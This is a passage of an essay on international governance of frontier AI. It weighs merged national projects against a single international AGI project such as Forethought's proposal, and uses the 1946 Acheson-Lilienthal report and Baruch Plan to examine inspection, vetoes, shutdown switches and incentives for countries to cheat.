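An American merger wouldn't give the United States new authority over DeepSeek or Moonshot, which could still train models in China and publish the weights. An allied partnership would remove a few more competitors, such as Mistral, and give its members firmer control over chips. But Belfield thinks letting China join would be too dangerous because of the risk of espionage, so the most important foreign rival would remain outside.

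A merger could make an agreement with China easier to carry out. The American government could commit its own project directly, without first passing a law to bind three companies. Inspectors would have fewer organisations to visit. Belfield adds that an allied project would need to tell its members about its training runs, and could pass some of this information to adversaries without revealing how its models work.

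Merging could also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese negotiators might trust a company with foreign customers and shareholders more than a secret project run by the American security services. And if each country merged its own companies, the two governments would be racing each other directly. In the simple race model, fewer competitors usually reduce the risk, but greater hostility increases it.

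The merged project would have more time to be careful, as long as it kept its lead. In the example at the start of this section, it could pause for three months instead of one. If making the next model safe took two years, the project would still need China to pause too, and the United States would have to verify that China had.

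## Would a single international project end the enforcement problem?

A worldwide project would have no foreign competitor, because the countries that might have competed would own it together. American officials and scientists proposed a very similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, and they had the same worry about enforcement that people now have about AI.

### Why inspection looked hopeless in 1946

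In January 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. People usually call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee appointed the group, and David Lilienthal, who chaired it.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started by looking for a workable inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would never work. Producing nuclear power and building a bomb involve the same activities for much of the way, so inspectors would have to work out what each country intended.

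The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job well. A single enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, but talented scientists wouldn't want to spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

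The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and run safer kinds of reactor under licence.

This would make violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to discover where the uranium goes. But when only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called this a "red light". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), merely having an enrichment plant would also have broken the rules.

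The authority would still have needed to do some inspections. It would have searched the world for uranium, and might have asked an international court for access to sites it suspected. It also couldn't have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them, so the consultants proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized the ones on its territory, the others could then seize the ones on theirs. The final safeguard was that the rivals of a country that cheated could build bombs too.

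### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

Baruch's biggest change concerned penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. A country would commit an offence if it had an atomic bomb or material for one, seized the authority's property, interfered with its work, or ran a dangerous project without its licence.

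The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, so any of them could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over such punishments. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Some people thought this missed the point. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. He also argued that winning a vote there wouldn't make a war with the Soviet Union any less terrible.

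### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy the existing ones within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) reported that he insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances". Under this plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

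The American plan asked the Soviet Union to take a similar risk. The United States could keep making bombs until some later stage, but the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits near the beginning. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

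Gromyko made further objections at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), saying that the plan was meant to secure a monopoly for one country and that giving up the veto would violate the UN Charter. A few weeks later, as *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reported, he added that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs.

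Soviet officials also doubted that the authority would really be international. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, expected it to be "probably… American". He had some reason to think so, since ten of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

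Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb more than a year earlier, and the papers don't show that he wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

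American support for the Baruch Plan was also weak. Many officials valued the American nuclear monopoly and expected it to last for years, and Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no real compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that clearer, better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have saved it.

Nobody tested the consultants' idea, so we can learn little from its failure about whether international ownership would have worked. The failure does suggest that rivals have to trust the owner before they hand anything over, and that they will argue about who goes first.

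### One project for the world's AI

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, proposed in the *Financial Times* that the most ambitious AI research should happen only on an "island", a very secure facility cut off from outside networks, and be banned everywhere else. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would share the benefits.

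The MAGIC paper deliberately does not address whether countries would agree to the ban or how they would enforce it. It therefore describes what the world could do after solving the enforcement problem.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes into much more detail. In 2024, two Forethought researchers concluded that merging the Western projects would probably be harmful. The 2026 paper raises some of the same concerns about concentrated power, but tentatively concludes that an international project would be better than an American government project or regulated private companies.

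The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares, as could large companies. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

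The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause. Forethought accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That seems very high next to the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

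Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOPs unless the project approved. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably kept to the same limit and didn't attack members. They would receive a small share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

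| Who owns the project | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries and companies that join later | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Votes would depend on shares. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic goals or the release of a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, and so could any four of the other founders.

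These limits on American power depend on small details. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, a requirement that Forethought's draft treaty leaves out.

Penalties are also major decisions, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Baruch had tried to abolish the veto to solve this problem.

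Forethought relies on physical safeguards instead. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

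### A partnership without the superpowers

The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose for countries other than the United States and China has a different purpose. They think that if mid-sized economies rely on foreign AI, its owners can cut them off or exploit them, and that if they avoid it, they will fall behind.

In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of only about 79,000 H100 chips. But the EU plans to have five large computing centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. If these chips were as fast as H100s, half a million of them could do about 1.7×10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which would exceed Forethought's limit.

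The partnership would add a project without replacing any, but it could help bring about a joint project. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition first, to get better terms from the United States. They might threaten to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", unless Washington shared control.

### Two models of sharing

People who want an international AI project often mention the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought prefers Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

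| | CERN | Intelsat in its early years | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One for each member country | By investment, with about 61% for the US | By investment, with 52% for the US |
| Results | Published | Sold as a service | Sold or withheld, with secret model weights |
| Rival projects | Allowed | Discouraged among members | Banned above a compute limit |

CERN shows that countries can share an expensive laboratory for decades. But it has never had a monopoly. The United States ran a competing collider, the Tevatron, until 2011, and this harmed no one. CERN's members also don't have to worry much about theft, because CERN publishes its results and a particle collider isn't useful as a weapon.

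Intelsat is a closer match because it dealt with a valuable technology in which the United States was far ahead. A small group of countries founded it under temporary rules, and the American share of the votes fell as dozens more joined. Forethought's draft treaty follows Intelsat in starting with temporary rules, with permanent ones due by 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first.

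Intelsat was less successful as a monopoly. The biggest rival, the Soviet Union, stayed out and in 1971 set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. Intelsat's members, of which the United States was the biggest owner, had agreed to consult it before starting international satellite systems that might compete with it. But in 1984 President Reagan decided that such systems were in America's interest, and American companies began to compete with Intelsat. This hardly mattered for satellites, but if a second AI project could cause a catastrophe, a rival staying out or a member starting to compete would defeat the purpose of having only one.

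### Enforcing the monopoly

A worldwide project would need its members to agree to work together, and everyone to agree not to build frontier AI anywhere else. Working together could remove much of the rivalry between members. But the ban on other projects would be much like the proposed treaty against superintelligence, with an exception for one laboratory. Like any other international ban, it would need a way to detect violations and someone willing to punish them.

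The ban would also start from a worse position than the 1946 plan, which was meant to stop other countries from getting atomic bombs when only the United States had them. China already has several AI projects only months behind the American ones. An AI monopoly would have to begin by shutting those projects down, and it couldn't recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### What one project would make easier

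If a single project had a monopoly on frontier AI, inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether anyone else's models were safe. They would only have to show that a company such as Moonshot had trained a model above the limit without permission. Under common safety rules, they might instead spend months arguing with Moonshot about whether its tests were good enough.

The "red light" wouldn't be as clear as it was for uranium, though, because Forethought's plan would still let countries own big data centres and use them to run AI models. An inspector who found 300,000 chips in one place would have to find out what they were being used for.

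To get the clear signal that the consultants wanted in 1946, the project would have to own every large cluster of AI chips, which would include most of the computers that run the world's commercial AI. The consultants accepted something similar for nuclear energy, since they expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's own plants. But the nuclear power industry didn't exist yet, whereas governments would have to take the AI industry from its owners.

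A single project would also reduce the number of sites that need close inspection. Suppose the world has 1,000 large data centres, and rival projects train frontier models in 20 of them. To enforce common safety rules, inspectors would have to study the work at those 20 sites and check that nobody was secretly training at the other 980. If a single project needed only five sites, inspectors would have to study only those five, but check the other 995. They would also have to search just as hard for hidden data centres.

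As algorithms improved, the project would have to lower its compute limit to keep catching dangerous training runs, and it would probably know when to do so. The consultants of 1946 thought that an authority without its own research would soon be unable to recognise new dangers. Because the project would work at the frontier of AI, it would be among the first to learn that a new method made small training runs dangerous, while an ordinary inspectorate might find out only after someone had used the method.

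### What one project would make harder

Countries would find it much harder to agree on who is in charge of a single project than to agree on a safety test. A country that joins the project gives up control of its own AI in exchange for a vote, while accepting a test would let it keep that control. If more members can block a decision, each has less to fear from the others, but the project will get stuck more often.

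The shutdown switches involve the same trade-off. Suppose any founder can use them alone, and each has a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or to force a concession. With nine founders, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Requiring several founders to agree makes such a shutdown less likely, but it also gives a country that wants to seize the data centres more time before the others can shut them down.

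Trusting the host countries would also be harder than with nuclear plants. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, and other countries could use that time to respond. A country that seized a data centre with a working model could use the model the same day. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would protect stored copies, but today's chips generally can't run a model without decrypting its weights, so the weights would be at risk whenever the model was in use.

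Spreading the project's data centres around the world, as the consultants wanted to do with nuclear plants, would stop any one host country from seizing them all, but more countries would have the chance to seize the ones they host.

If members left the project, the race could restart in a worse form. Forethought's draft treaty has no rules for withdrawal. A country that left would keep its data centres, and its engineers would go home with everything they had learned. If several members left at once, they would all have similar knowledge, and none would have much of a lead that it could use to work on safety.

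**Correcting a shared mistake** might take longer too. The consultants of 1946 thought the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium, making them usable in reactors but not easily in bombs, and then lease them to countries all over the world. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, people at the time believed denaturing was technically possible, but it wasn't. An authority acting on this belief would have spread bomb material while thinking it was safe.

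An AI project could make this kind of mistake about how to control its models, and all its members would depend on the same models. Under Forethought's rules, the United States or any four of the other founders could block a change to the AI's basic goals. This would help stop one country from changing the AI for its own benefit, but it could also stop the others from repairing it.

### Would members have less reason to cheat?

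Supporters of a joint project can reply that its members would have less reason to cheat than parties to a treaty would. A country that owned part of the project would profit from its success, and would lose those profits if the other members caught it building a rival.

How well a single project deters a member country from cheating depends on the size of the country's share and its chance of winning alone. Suppose control of the most advanced AI is worth 100 and a member's share is 20%. The member gets 20 if it stays honest. If it cheats, it gets 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so cheating has a higher expected value when the chance of success is above 20%.

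| Country | Share | Cheating pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% |
| An average founder other than the US | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| China, in good standing but not a member | About 0.9% | 0.9% |
| China, if it bought every share on sale | About 24% | 24% |

China's 0.9% comes from Forethought's rule for the 10% of shares set aside for countries in good standing. The project would divide half of those shares equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.86% of all shares for its population and another 0.03% as one of about 190 countries.

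A share of 1.9% should be enough for New Zealand, which has almost no chance of building the world's best AI alone. The reply is much less reassuring about the two countries that matter most.

The United States would have the largest share, but also the best opportunity to cheat. Half of the project's data centres would be on its territory, and its companies would probably do most of the work. If it thought it had a 70% chance of successfully taking over the project, a 52% share wouldn't be enough to deter it. The shutdown switches and divided weights would have to lower that chance.

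The United States might also prefer not to join. Suppose it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race alone, and counts both a rival's victory and a disaster as worth nothing. A 52% share of a perfectly safe project is then better than racing only if the winner's AI has more than a 35% chance of causing a disaster, since 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Someone who puts that chance at 5% would see the project as giving away American power.

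Forethought has other arguments for American membership. Allies could share the costs, provide researchers and promise the project their best chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold all of this. Forethought admits many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was close.

China would have a much weaker reason to comply. A payment of 0.9% is very little for closing down Moonshot, DeepSeek and the rest of its frontier projects. The threat to cut off AI-related trade would be a stronger deterrent. If China also lost 10 in trade when cheating failed, cheating would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 10%. But the members would have to impose this sanction on one of the world's largest economies. The single project would then deter China mainly through the threat of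 punishment, as a treaty would, with the profits adding very little.

The members would also decide whether China was in good standing, and the United States could block a decision in China's favour. China would give up its own AI for benefits that depended on American goodwill. Gromyko's complaint about a monopoly for one country would apply here too.

China could gain a real stake in the project by buying all the shares on sale, but it still wouldn't have the more than one-third of votes needed to block a major decision. It would probably want to be a founder with a veto of its own. Forethought assumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. If it did, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on every major decision, including those about penalties. Two governments that could agree on such decisions might also be able to agree on common rules for separate projects.

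If the United States and China ran a project together, their engineers would work side by side and see what the other country knew. They would learn far more this way than from occasional inspections under a treaty, but they could also take that knowledge home to a secret project.
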